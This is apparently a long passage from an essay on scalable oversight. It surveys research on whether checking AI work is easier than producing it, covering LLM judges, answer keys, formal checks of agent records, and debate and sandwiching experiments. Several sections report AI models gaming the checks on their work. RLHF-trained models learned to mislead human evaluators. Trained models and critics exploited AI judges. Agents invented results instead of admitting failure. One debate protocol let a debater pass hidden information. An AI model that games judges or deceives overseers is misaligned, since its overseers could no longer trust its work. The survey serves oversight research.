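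Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If an expert needed one week to check each of the 419 manuscripts without a Lean proof, checking them all would take more than eight years. The one-week figure is invented, and is probably too low for the harder manuscripts. These figures compare a human checker with an AI maker, so they don't show that the gap in cost has reversed. The same expert might need years to find one of these proofs, so checking is still faster than making for her. But she has to keep up with a model that works much faster than she does.

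Producing a result can also be cheap. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the ten results of August cost about $2,000 in text generation. That is about $200 per result, far less than the cost of a week of a mathematician's time.

More expert time would not help where the information needed for a check is unpublished. OpenAI did not publish the prompts behind the October manuscripts, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the model received. Later that month the company announced a proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Until then, mathematicians outside the committee cannot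 check it, however skilled they are and however much time they have.

### GPT-4 on problems that are easy to check

In all these cases the gap is a property of the task. A checker benefits from it only by actually using the cheap method, and language models have not always done so. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on problems whose solutions a short program can check:

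- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour.
- **Blocksworld:** plan a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same planning problems with the ordinary words replaced, so that one action becomes "succumb".

Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 propose a solution, then asked it in a separate query whether the solution was correct. If the verdict was no, they added the criticism to the next prompt and GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, a reliable program checked the solutions and returned only whether each was right or wrong. They ran each version on 100 problems of each kind. They also tested GPT-4's verdicts separately, on 4,100 proposed solutions for the Game of 24 and 500 for each of the other problems.

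| Problem | Solved at first attempt | Solved with GPT-4 checking | Solved with a program checking | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 6.5% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 19% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97% |

Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld. It was worse than useless in graph colouring, where GPT-4 accepted 5 of the 118 correct colourings and 25 of the 382 wrong ones, so a wrong colouring was more likely to pass than a correct one. Its overall accuracy as a checker was 72 per cent, but rejecting every colouring would have scored 76 per cent.

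The difficulty of the checks does not seem to explain the errors. Checking a colouring means comparing the two colours at the ends of each connection. GPT-4 rejected 15 per cent of correct plans in Blocksworld and 97 per cent in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules under different names. In the Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

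Stechly and colleagues suggest that a problem's formal difficulty may have little effect on a model that works by approximate retrieval, recalling things similar to its training data instead of carrying out the steps. The effect of renaming fits that explanation, but it would also fit a model that attempts the steps and makes mistakes when the words are unfamiliar. Either way, the time an ideal checker would need poorly predicted how well GPT-4 would check.

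A reliable verdict mattered more than detailed criticism. Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times, with no feedback, and had the program pick out a correct answer. This solved 42 per cent of the Game of 24 problems and 44 per cent of the colourings. Choosing the most common of 15 answers, without any checker, solved 6 and 14 per cent respectively.

These results are out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023. The newer judges that Lin and colleagues tested leaned towards approval, whereas GPT-4's main failing on colourings was rejecting correct ones. A model that can run code can get round the colouring problem simply by writing and running the short program.

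Stechly and colleagues recommended letting models guess and having a reliable external checker judge the guesses. AI formalisation in Lean works much like this, with the model revising its proof until Lean accepts it. This process removes the risk that a model wrongly approves its own formal proof. But it can also turn a faulty written proof into a valid formal one, as in the polynomial example, because Lean tests only whether the formal proof is valid.

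## Can time, skill and knowledge replace one another?

Someone might object that the three senses are really one, because effort is the only real resource and both skill and knowledge come from it. A chemist's skill came from years of study. A missing fact, on this view, is one that nobody has yet made the effort to find out, like the project's earnings before Townsend's investor orders an audit.

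### What an argument can do for an ideal reasoner

To test the objection, imagine a judge who draws every consequence of the available evidence instantly. Write Y for the right verdict, X for the evidence the judge has, and M for an argument that somebody presents. If the author of M used nothing but X, then

P(Y | X, M) = P(Y | X),

because the judge could have worked out M without hearing it. In the notation of information theory, I(Y; M | X) = 0, which means that M carries no information about Y to someone who already has X.

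Suppose a judge must decide whether White can force a win from a certain chess position. A grandmaster who points out the winning moves helps an amateur a great deal, but the ideal judge has already seen them. Now suppose the judge must decide whether White's player cheated, and a witness saw him reading moves off a phone. The ideal judge learns as much from the witness as the amateur does.

If an argument helps a judge who already has all the evidence, the judge lacked time or skill, not knowledge. For this test, the evidence has to include everything in the public literature, because textbook facts count as skill. If a debater tells the judge that a compound is toxic, the judge has gained information, but could also have found it in a library.

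Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, apply this reasoning to debates between language models. Their ideal judge starts with the odds that X gives and multiplies them by

P(M | Y = 1, X) / P(M | Y = 0, X)

for each message. A message that is equally likely whichever answer is right multiplies the odds by 1. Debaters who argue for their assigned sides whatever the truth may send only messages of this kind, so competition alone does not guarantee that an ideal judge will learn anything. Chen and colleagues accept that debates have been informative in some experiments.

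A real judge may be persuaded by a useless argument that an ideal judge could ignore. Chen and colleagues had pairs of language models debate whether another model's response contained an error. For four of the six pairs, the verdicts after debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better debater did alone, on a measure that gives extra weight to catching errors. An ideal judge with the same evidence could always have matched the better debater.

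The objection is therefore half right. Time and skill merge for an ideal reasoner, who needs neither time nor training, but knowledge remains separate. For real checkers, time and skill are separate too, because people acquire skill slowly. GPQA's non-experts could not become chemists in half an hour with web access, though they might have done so with several years at university. Still, people can often use one resource in place of another, and the practical question is how much of one they need to replace a given amount of the other.

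### An answer key in place of expertise

A checker who has the right answer may need much less skill. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an answer key helps language models that act as judges. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked the 1,200 responses. Five of the models also judged responses, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the annotators'.

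They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the results were:

| Reference answer the judge received | Agreement with annotators |
| --- | --- |
| A human expert's | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's, which annotators had confirmed as correct | 0.61 |
| The answer to a different question | 0.50 |
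| None | 0.46 |
| A human expert's, edited to make it wrong | 0.21 |

Whether the key was right mattered more than who wrote it. The difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error, but results were much worse with a wrong key than with no key.

A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could judge better with human experts' answers than GPT-4o could without them, even though Qwen answered only 46 per cent of the finance questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 68 per cent.

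A judge's own answer is a poor substitute for a correct answer key. When GPT-4o used its own answers as the key to choose between two responses, its agreement with the annotators was only 0.16 on questions it could not answer correctly. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that giving judges their own earlier answers ties their verdicts more closely to whether they could answer the question.

An ideal reasoner would not need most of these keys, because the questions state the facts of the case and the accounting rules are public. A key records an answer that took an expert's skill to produce, so the judge only has to compare the response with it. The 160 finance questions each took about an hour to write, answer and verify. The experts' answers then served as keys for 960 responses from six models, which comes to about ten minutes of expert time per response. With sixty models it would be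 about one minute. But a key only helps with the question it answers, and scalable oversight is largely about questions that no expert has answered yet.

The judge must also follow the key. Language models sometimes stick to what they learned in training when a reference answer contradicts it.

### Who writes the answer key?

If experts are scarce, a language model could write the answer key instead. GPT-4 wrote the keys for the 40 questions that Krumdick and colleagues took from the existing test, and 15 of those keys had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

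Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested whether models that judge answers well can also write good answer keys. In one task, a model sees a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judges the words one at a time or lists all that fit. A program can apply the rule exactly, so the right answer is always known.

As Qwen2.5 models increased from 3 to 72 billion parameters, their F1 score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. Even the largest model scored lower at listing than the smallest did at judging. The models scored about 0.99 when asked to write the rule as a short program, so their errors did not come from misreading the rule.

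A programming task usually has no such rule to restate, only a description and a few examples, so the answer key is a set of tests that a correct program should pass. Models that judged programs with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90 wrote tests that only 19 to 42 per cent of correct programs passed, often because the tests required things the task didn't specify. The models chose inputs that could expose errors but got the expected outputs wrong. When the researchers replaced those outputs with a correct program's, the tests still caught 94 per cent of wrong programs.

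That repair requires already having a correct program, and so does the simpler remedy of discarding any set of tests that rejects a program known to be correct. Discarding these sets cut the share of correct programs rejected from 58–92 per cent to 5 per cent or less, but left only 5 to 39 per cent of the test sets.

Reviewing the key doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers planted errors in keys, models found wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check an entry that is there but has to think of a missing one unprompted, which is Wentworth's point about knowing which questions to ask.

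All these models wrote their keys in one attempt, without reasoning first. On a task with a simple rule, letting GPT-5.1 reason shrank the difference between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01, so extra computation made up for missing skill there. Reasoning helped less reliably with writing tests, where it cut the difference from 0.27 to 0.10 for an Anthropic Opus model but did not reduce it for GPT-5.1.

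### A solver in place of careful reasoning

A checker can also hand part of the reasoning to a tool. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, describe a system for checking what AI agents have done:

1. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions.
2. Ordinary software reads the answers from the record of the agent's actions where it can, and the language model answers the remaining questions.
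3. The language model writes the requirements as rules in Dafny, a language for formally checked programs.
4. An automated solver called Z3 decides whether the facts satisfy every rule.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip for at most $800, and says that if it books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The trip is within budget at $750, but the hotel stay starts a day too early. A language model reading the whole record might miss this, whereas the solver only has to compare the two dates.

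Zhou and colleagues tested the system on agents that sometimes invented results instead of admitting failure. The judges and agents were Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Ordinary language-model judges classified 78 to 85 per cent of the records correctly when the agent was the 7B model, but only 62 to 71 per cent when it was the 72B model. With the formal checks, accuracy stayed between 91 and 96 per cent, and a 7B judge classified more than 90 per cent of the 72B agent's records correctly.

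These figures measure agreement with stronger models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus examined each record three times, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. A deception missed in most of those examinations would count as honest behaviour.

The gain also depended heavily on the task. With Claude 4.5 Opus as the judge, the formal checks added 24 to 31 percentage points on the deception test. On everyday errands such as ordering food and booking travel, they added only 5 to 12 points, and accuracy was between 64 and 82 per cent.

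Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage to the mathematical guarantees of formal proof, because Claude scored only 70 to 80 per cent on the deception test when it could write and run Python programs instead. But once the facts of the trip are settled, Python can compare two dates as reliably as Z3, so some of the advantage may come from breaking the request into small questions rather than from proof.

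Most remaining errors arise when the language model breaks down the request or reads facts from the record. The solver replaces the skill of combining facts correctly, but someone or something still has to understand what the user wanted. The solver also cannot check an action that is missing from the record.

### Why a weak judge saves at most half the expert labels

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a new model is right. Experts could mark a random sample of its answers, but their time is expensive. A cheaper judge, such as an older model, could mark thousands.

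The judge's verdicts can be badly misleading on their own. Suppose a test has only yes-or-no questions, and every new model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right and some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best new model gets the lowest score.

The usual remedy is to have experts mark a small random sample as well. The evaluator works out how far the judge's marks differ from the experts' on that sample and corrects the judge's overall average by that amount. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much expert labour any correction of this kind can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts', the number of expert labels falls by at most a factor of

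1 / (1 − ρ²),

even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. They also prove that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the new model is right. The factor is then at most 2.

For example, if the new model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, a judge that is no more accurate makes at least 100 mistakes when checking them. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. Every answer it approves is then correct, but so are half of the answers it rejects.

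The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance that the judge's verdicts leave unexplained. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, it is zero for the 800 approved answers and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the 200 rejected ones, an average of 0.05. The experts therefore have to mark 56 per cent (0.05/0.09) as many answers as they would without the judge. For a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 50.5 per cent.

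If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, it rejects at least as many right answers as wrong ones, even if some of its mistakes are accepting wrong answers. A rejected answer is therefore at least as likely to be right as wrong.

In practice the savings were often smaller. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, Dorner and colleagues found that yes-or-no marks from leading models could save more than half the labels only when the model being tested was the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem also applies to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they mark.

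The limit doesn't apply when checking is much easier than answering, because the judge can be more accurate than the model. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of expert labels needed by up to a factor of 20. Experts might also save some effort by choosing which answers to mark, since the theorem assumes a random sample. The theorem also covers only measuring a model's average accuracy, not deciding whether to accept particular answers.

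### Pricing skill as expert time

Economists often put different resources on one scale by giving them prices. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, do this for human checking with the formula

cost of checking = w(S) × t / S.

Here S is the checker's experience, w(S) is the wage of a checker with that experience, and t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was good. For a compiler error, t is milliseconds, and for an investment in a new company it may be years. The cost rises with t because somebody is liable for the result until it is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the result without waiting.

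Whether it pays to hire a more experienced checker depends on the wage. With invented numbers and t = 10:

| Checker | Experience S | Wage w | Cost of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| Experienced | 5 | 60 | 120 |
| Leading expert | 10 | 200 | 200 |

The leading expert is ten times as effective as the novice but also costs ten times as much. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "verification cost disease", in which experts' wages rise faster than their efficiency. Companies may then find it cheaper to use AI output without checking it.

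Their model also gives a precise form to the idea that skill is stored effort. Experience grows with the time people spend on work and practice, and a fixed share *d* of it fades each year. It settles where the gains balance the losses, at

S = (time on work + time on practice) / *d*.

If people spend 40 per cent of their time on work that builds experience, do no separate practice and lose a tenth of their experience a year, their experience, S, settles at 4. If AI does half of that work, S gradually falls to 2, and at the same wage every check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues propose making up the loss with deliberate practice, including simulations. In this model people can turn time into skill, but they have to put in that time years before the check.

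The formula leaves out several things that decide whether a particular check will succeed. It sets no minimum level of skill, so it implies that a novice with a tenth of an expert's experience can do the expert's job at ten times the cost, before any difference in wages. The results of GPQA's non-experts suggest that extra time can't replace expertise on some questions, at least within the time anyone would allow. The formula also treats experience as a single number, so a tax lawyer's twenty years count for as much in chemistry as in tax law. It omits accuracy too, so it gives the same cost for a check that misses one error in a hundred and one that misses half.

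Information enters the formula only through the delay *t*. Better records shorten the delay, and Catalini and colleagues treat AI reasoning that nobody can inspect as an infinite delay. That makes checking infinitely expensive for everyone, which is reasonable for a fact that nobody can obtain. But someone with the key to a locked file can read it in a minute, while a far more experienced person without the key may never get in. The delay then depends on whether the person checking has access, and the formula has no term for that.

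### What no amount of time can buy

No amount of time or skill can recover a fact that left no accessible trace. For example, even an ideal reasoner guessing the result of an unrecorded coin toss would be wrong half the time.

A secret key is different in principle. In the cat-picture example, an ideal reasoner could immediately work out C's private key from the public one, so it would not be missing any information. Real checkers are far from being able to do this. An ordinary secret key of 128 binary digits has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

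Someone who has the key can decrypt a message in a fraction of a second. For everyone else, a shortage of computation has the same effect as a shortage of knowledge. The shortage of computation might end if someone discovers a faster method or builds a new kind of computer, but neither would recover the result of the coin toss.

Whether a checker can gain knowledge by spending time or money therefore depends partly on when they act. Before an AI agent starts work, its overseers can set up a secure log of its actions with little time or money. If they wait until something looks wrong, the evidence may no longer exist, and no amount of time or money would recover it.

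## Does easier checking survive a maker who is trying to pass?

Most of the checkers described so far checked work that nobody had selected to get past them. A student's exam answer or an ordinary pull request may contain errors, but only those its maker happened to make. Work can also reach a checker because similar work was approved before. A freelancer repeats what clients accepted last time, and reinforcement learning shifts a model towards outputs that scored well. Selection for approval favours correct work, but it also favours wrong work that the checker accepts, even if the maker doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

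### The same checker facing different errors

In the make-and-check loop's starting case, the maker is right one time in five, and the checker accepts 95 per cent of correct work and 10 per cent of wrong work. Suppose the 10 per cent arises because a tenth of the wrong answers have a hidden flaw that the checker always misses, while the checker catches every other error. If half of the maker's wrong answers come to have hidden flaws, false acceptance rises from 0.1 to 0.5, although the checker is exactly as good as before. With everything else equal, the formulas give:

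| | False acceptance 0.1 | False acceptance 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of attempts accepted | 27% | 59% |
| Cost per accepted item | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Cost per correct accepted item | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Wrong share of accepted items | 30% | 68% |

Each correct item costs the same as before, but the checker now also accepts five times as much wrong work. A manager who tracked only the cost per accepted item would wrongly conclude that the process had become twice as efficient.

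The manager could also see that the acceptance rate had doubled, but that might be because the maker had improved. If the maker had gone from 20 to 58 per cent correct and false acceptance had stayed at 0.1, the checker would also accept 59 per cent of attempts, and only 7 per cent of the accepted items would be wrong.

Selection can improve the work before it makes it worse. Suppose a developer retrains the maker in rounds, and after each round the maker produces each kind of answer in proportion to its share of the approved ones. From the same starting case, this gives:

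| Rounds of selection | Correct answers | Approved answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 27% |
| 1 | 70% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 97% |
| 20 | 47% | 98% |
| 50 | 16% | 99% |

The first round removes every error the checker can catch, leaving only correct answers and answers with hidden flaws. The checker rejects 5 per cent of the correct answers but none of the flawed ones, so each further round makes flawed answers slightly more common while the approval rate keeps rising. In this model, a kind of wrong answer becomes more common relative to correct answers only if the checker accepts it more often than it accepts correct ones. If the checker never rejected correct work, accuracy would stay at 71 per cent after the first round.

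Real training is messier, because it can also produce kinds of answers that the maker never gave before. But *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes two training runs in which an AI judge came to accept more than 99 per cent of the model's complete but wrong answers.

Some checks still work when the maker is selected for passing them. Repeated rounds of Freivalds' check are almost certain to catch a wrong matrix product, whichever wrong matrix the maker submits, so no kind of error gives the maker a good chance of passing. A claim that a reviewer catches 90 per cent of errors is much weaker, because that figure is an average over the errors in some sample, and a maker selected for passing review may end up making mostly the kinds of error the reviewer misses.

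Even an exact check guarantees only what it tests, so a maker rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts can still submit a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### What can the checker notice?

A maker can use up a checker's time by submitting more work. A reviewer with six hours can spend 15 minutes on each of 24 reports, but only three minutes on each if 120 arrive. The reviewer can see this happening from the time left and the number of reports waiting.

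Checkers get no warning when a plausible error exceeds their skill, because accepting it feels the same as accepting correct work. An employer can test checkers by planting known errors, but this only measures how often they accept errors like those, and the errors that survive selection may be quite different.

A checker who lacks knowledge can notice an omission only if they know what should be there. An hour missing from a log is easy to spot, but if a house seller doesn't mention last winter's flood, the buyer may see no sign that anything was left out. Omission can also influence a checker whose verdict is right, so a correct verdict doesn't show that the checker heard a balanced account. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a formal model in which a debater can choose among several winning arguments, and can use that choice to convey information unrelated to the question.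 Each choice may be too small to affect who wins, but the amount of information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

A more dependable safeguard is to re-check a random sample of the *accepted* work by a better method. A sample of 100 items is easily enough to tell whether 7 per cent or 68 per cent of the accepted work is wrong. If the original checker was short of time, the same person can do this by working more slowly, but if they lacked skill or knowledge, the re-check requires an expert or access to the missing facts.

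### What people missed in three and ten minutes

An experiment from 2024 measured how training for approval affects human checkers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people evaluate language models' work before and after such training, without telling them which was which. There were two tasks:

- **Reading:** the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage, the argument and three minutes.
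- **Programming:** the model wrote a program to solve a given problem. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on tests of their own.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every step of training, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

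| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase in false acceptance. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models got better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the increase, rather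 than training in general.

The three-minute limit on the reading task left evaluators too little time to read the whole passage. At 250 words a minute, that would take about a quarter of an hour, so they could read a fifth of it or search for particular phrases. They might skip the sentence that decided the answer, but this was a lack of time rather than knowledge, because they had the whole passage in front of them. Small groups of people with no time limit produced the right answers in the dataset, so ordinary readers could find them.

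The programming result is harder to attribute. Evaluators spent about nine of their ten minutes on each program, and slightly longer when the model had been trained. They also wrote slightly more tests, but the trained model's wrong programs could pass them all. The evaluators might have written better tests with more time, or they might have lacked the skill to know which tests to try. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' ability, so their experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

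The time limit was the same before and after training, so it alone does not explain why checking got worse. It allowed some errors to go unnoticed, and training made the models produce more errors of that kind. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

### Training against an AI judge

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges during training, partly because people can't read fast enough. A single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, and a person would need about 50 hours to read one million. Zhou (*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, 2026) argues that when a model trains against its own judgments of the answers it is shown, those judgments stop tracking whether the answers are correct.

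Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent helps. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. *Reward hacking* means exploiting the judge's mistakes to earn more reward. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a judge that stayed the same throughout training. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

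In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge voted, and this critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution.

Much as in the rounds of selection above, the baseline's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, so checking used less computation as it became less reliable. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

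| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Right answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate raised peak accuracy by only two points, or 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the right answers. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more in practice than raising it, because a developer without the right answers can't tell when to stop training. But the debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Some of the delay in reward hacking may come from slower learning, though this would not obviously explain the higher peak.

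Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under fifty words. The baseline then hacked the judge sooner, and a single critique protected less than it had with the normal judge. When the model could also reply to the critique, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with one critique, so the extra turn made up for part of the judge's lost computation.

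### When the critic exploits the judge

Adding an opponent means the judge faces a second party that is trying to win. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic won almost every debate. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limits of up to 150 words per critique prevented the collapse. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

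A critic that always argues against the solution makes the judge reject correct work, whereas the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong work. Rejecting correct work would be a serious problem if people used the debate to decide which finished solutions to accept, but it may do less harm in training. Suppose the judge accepts 30 per cent of correct solutions and 2 per cent of wrong ones. Correct solutions are still fifteen times as likely as wrong ones to earn the reward, so training still favours them. After training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the model's first answer and discard the rest of the debate.

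This may help explain a result that seems contradictory. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way on easier mathematics problems, and solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of these problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

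A critic that recognises the truth may still be unable to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic directly on the right answers, and it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

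Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else prevents it. The claim doesn't seem to hold for a check like Freivalds', but it is plausible for an AI judge whose errors nobody can list in advance.

### Can a jury correct a judge's errors?

Several judges may be harder to exploit than one. If three judges each accept a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority accepts it only 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority accepts a wrong answer as often as a single judge does, 10 per cent of the time. If a wrong answer is convincing enough to fool each judge independently 70 per cent of the time, voting does worse than a single judge, because the majority accepts it 78 per cent of the time.

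In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument, diverse juries may reduce the risk, but larger juries will not help if their members share the same biases.

Some evidence suggests that human judges make systematic errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed judges' written explanations of their verdicts. In debates where one side used a biased argument, judges chose that side in 121 of 196 responses (62 per cent). Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, though the groups were small.

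AI judges share many mistakes too. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges and found that the best three-judge jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

Carro and colleagues tested human and AI juries on debates about scientific and technological developments. Individual human judges were right about 61 per cent of the time. Combining their verdicts raised accuracy only slightly, to 62.5 per cent by majority vote and 65.3 per cent when votes were weighted by confidence. Among AI judges, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels that mixed different models from 58 to 64 per cent. Panels of seven copies of the same model went from 51 to 48 per cent, but that drop could be due to chance. The judges on the mixed panels were also assigned different personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

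The debaters in these tests argued for assigned answers, and nobody had trained them to persuade the jury. A maker selected for passing a jury would tend to make the errors that most jurors miss, so a jury that is accurate on ordinary debates may become less accurate once its verdicts are used as the reward.

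## Which gap do oversight experiments create?

To test a method of oversight, researchers need work that the judge cannot reliably check alone, and they need to know the right verdict themselves. They usually get both by weakening the judge, which can mean limiting the judge's time, choosing a judge with less expertise or hiding some of the evidence. Each creates a different gap, and a method that makes up for one may not help with the others.

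### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called *sandwiching*, in an essay titled *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. As Bowman and colleagues explain it, researchers pick a task that a model could do better than most people but worse than experts, so the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. The experiment then runs in a loop:

1. Non-experts try to get the model to do the task reliably, for instance by training it or questioning it. They may not consult experts or anything that experts have written.
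2. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded.
3. Experts assess the model's work to see whether the non-experts are right.
4. The researchers improve the method and repeat the experiment.

Cotra's example is medical advice from GPT-3. The model's training data included more medical research than any clinician could read, along with discredited studies and uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training have to get only sound advice from it, without consulting clinicians or medical journals. The aim is to find a method that works on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to check the work of a system that outperforms every expert.

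Sandwiching does not specify what the non-experts should lack. In the medical example they lack skill rather than evidence, because the research is public. But an experimenter can also use people who are short of time or who have never seen the evidence.

Bowman and colleagues ran one experiment with specialist exam questions and another with long stories and a five-minute limit. Parrish and colleagues (2022) also used long stories and limited the judges' time. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Kenton and colleagues (2024) hid an article from the judge in some tasks and used no article in others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used weaker models as judges and showed them everything. Carro and colleagues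 recruited people with no expertise in the subject.

| Study | How the judge is weaker | Shortfall | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowman, exam questions | No specialist training or web search | Skill | 57% alone, 75% with an AI assistant |
| Bowman, stories | Five minutes per question | Cost (time) | 49% alone, 77% with an AI assistant |
| Parrish | Limited time with the story | Cost (time) | No significant gain from short debates |
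| Michael | Cannot see the story | Knowledge | 74% with consultancy, 84% with debate |
| Khan, AI judges | Cannot see the story | Knowledge | 48% alone, 54% with consultancy, 76% with debate |
| Khan, human judges | Cannot see the story | Knowledge | 60% alone, 78% with consultancy, 88% with debate |
| Kenton, hidden article | Cannot see the article, and most judges are weaker models | Knowledge, often skill too | Debate beats answering alone for three of four judges |
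| Kenton, no article | Most judges are weaker models | Skill | Mixed |
| Elasky | Weaker model | Skill | Debate beats consultancy on three of five model pairings |
| Carro, human judges | No expertise in the subject | Skill | 41% before debate, 58% after |

The percentages are not comparable across rows, because the questions, judges and kinds of help all differ.

### Exam questions and five-minute stories

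In both experiments, Bowman and colleagues let people question an AI assistant freely before choosing one of four answers. The exam questions came from MMLU, and participants answering them alone could not search the web. The stories came from QuALITY, a set of reading questions about texts of around 5,000 words. A text that long takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and people had the whole story but only five minutes per question.

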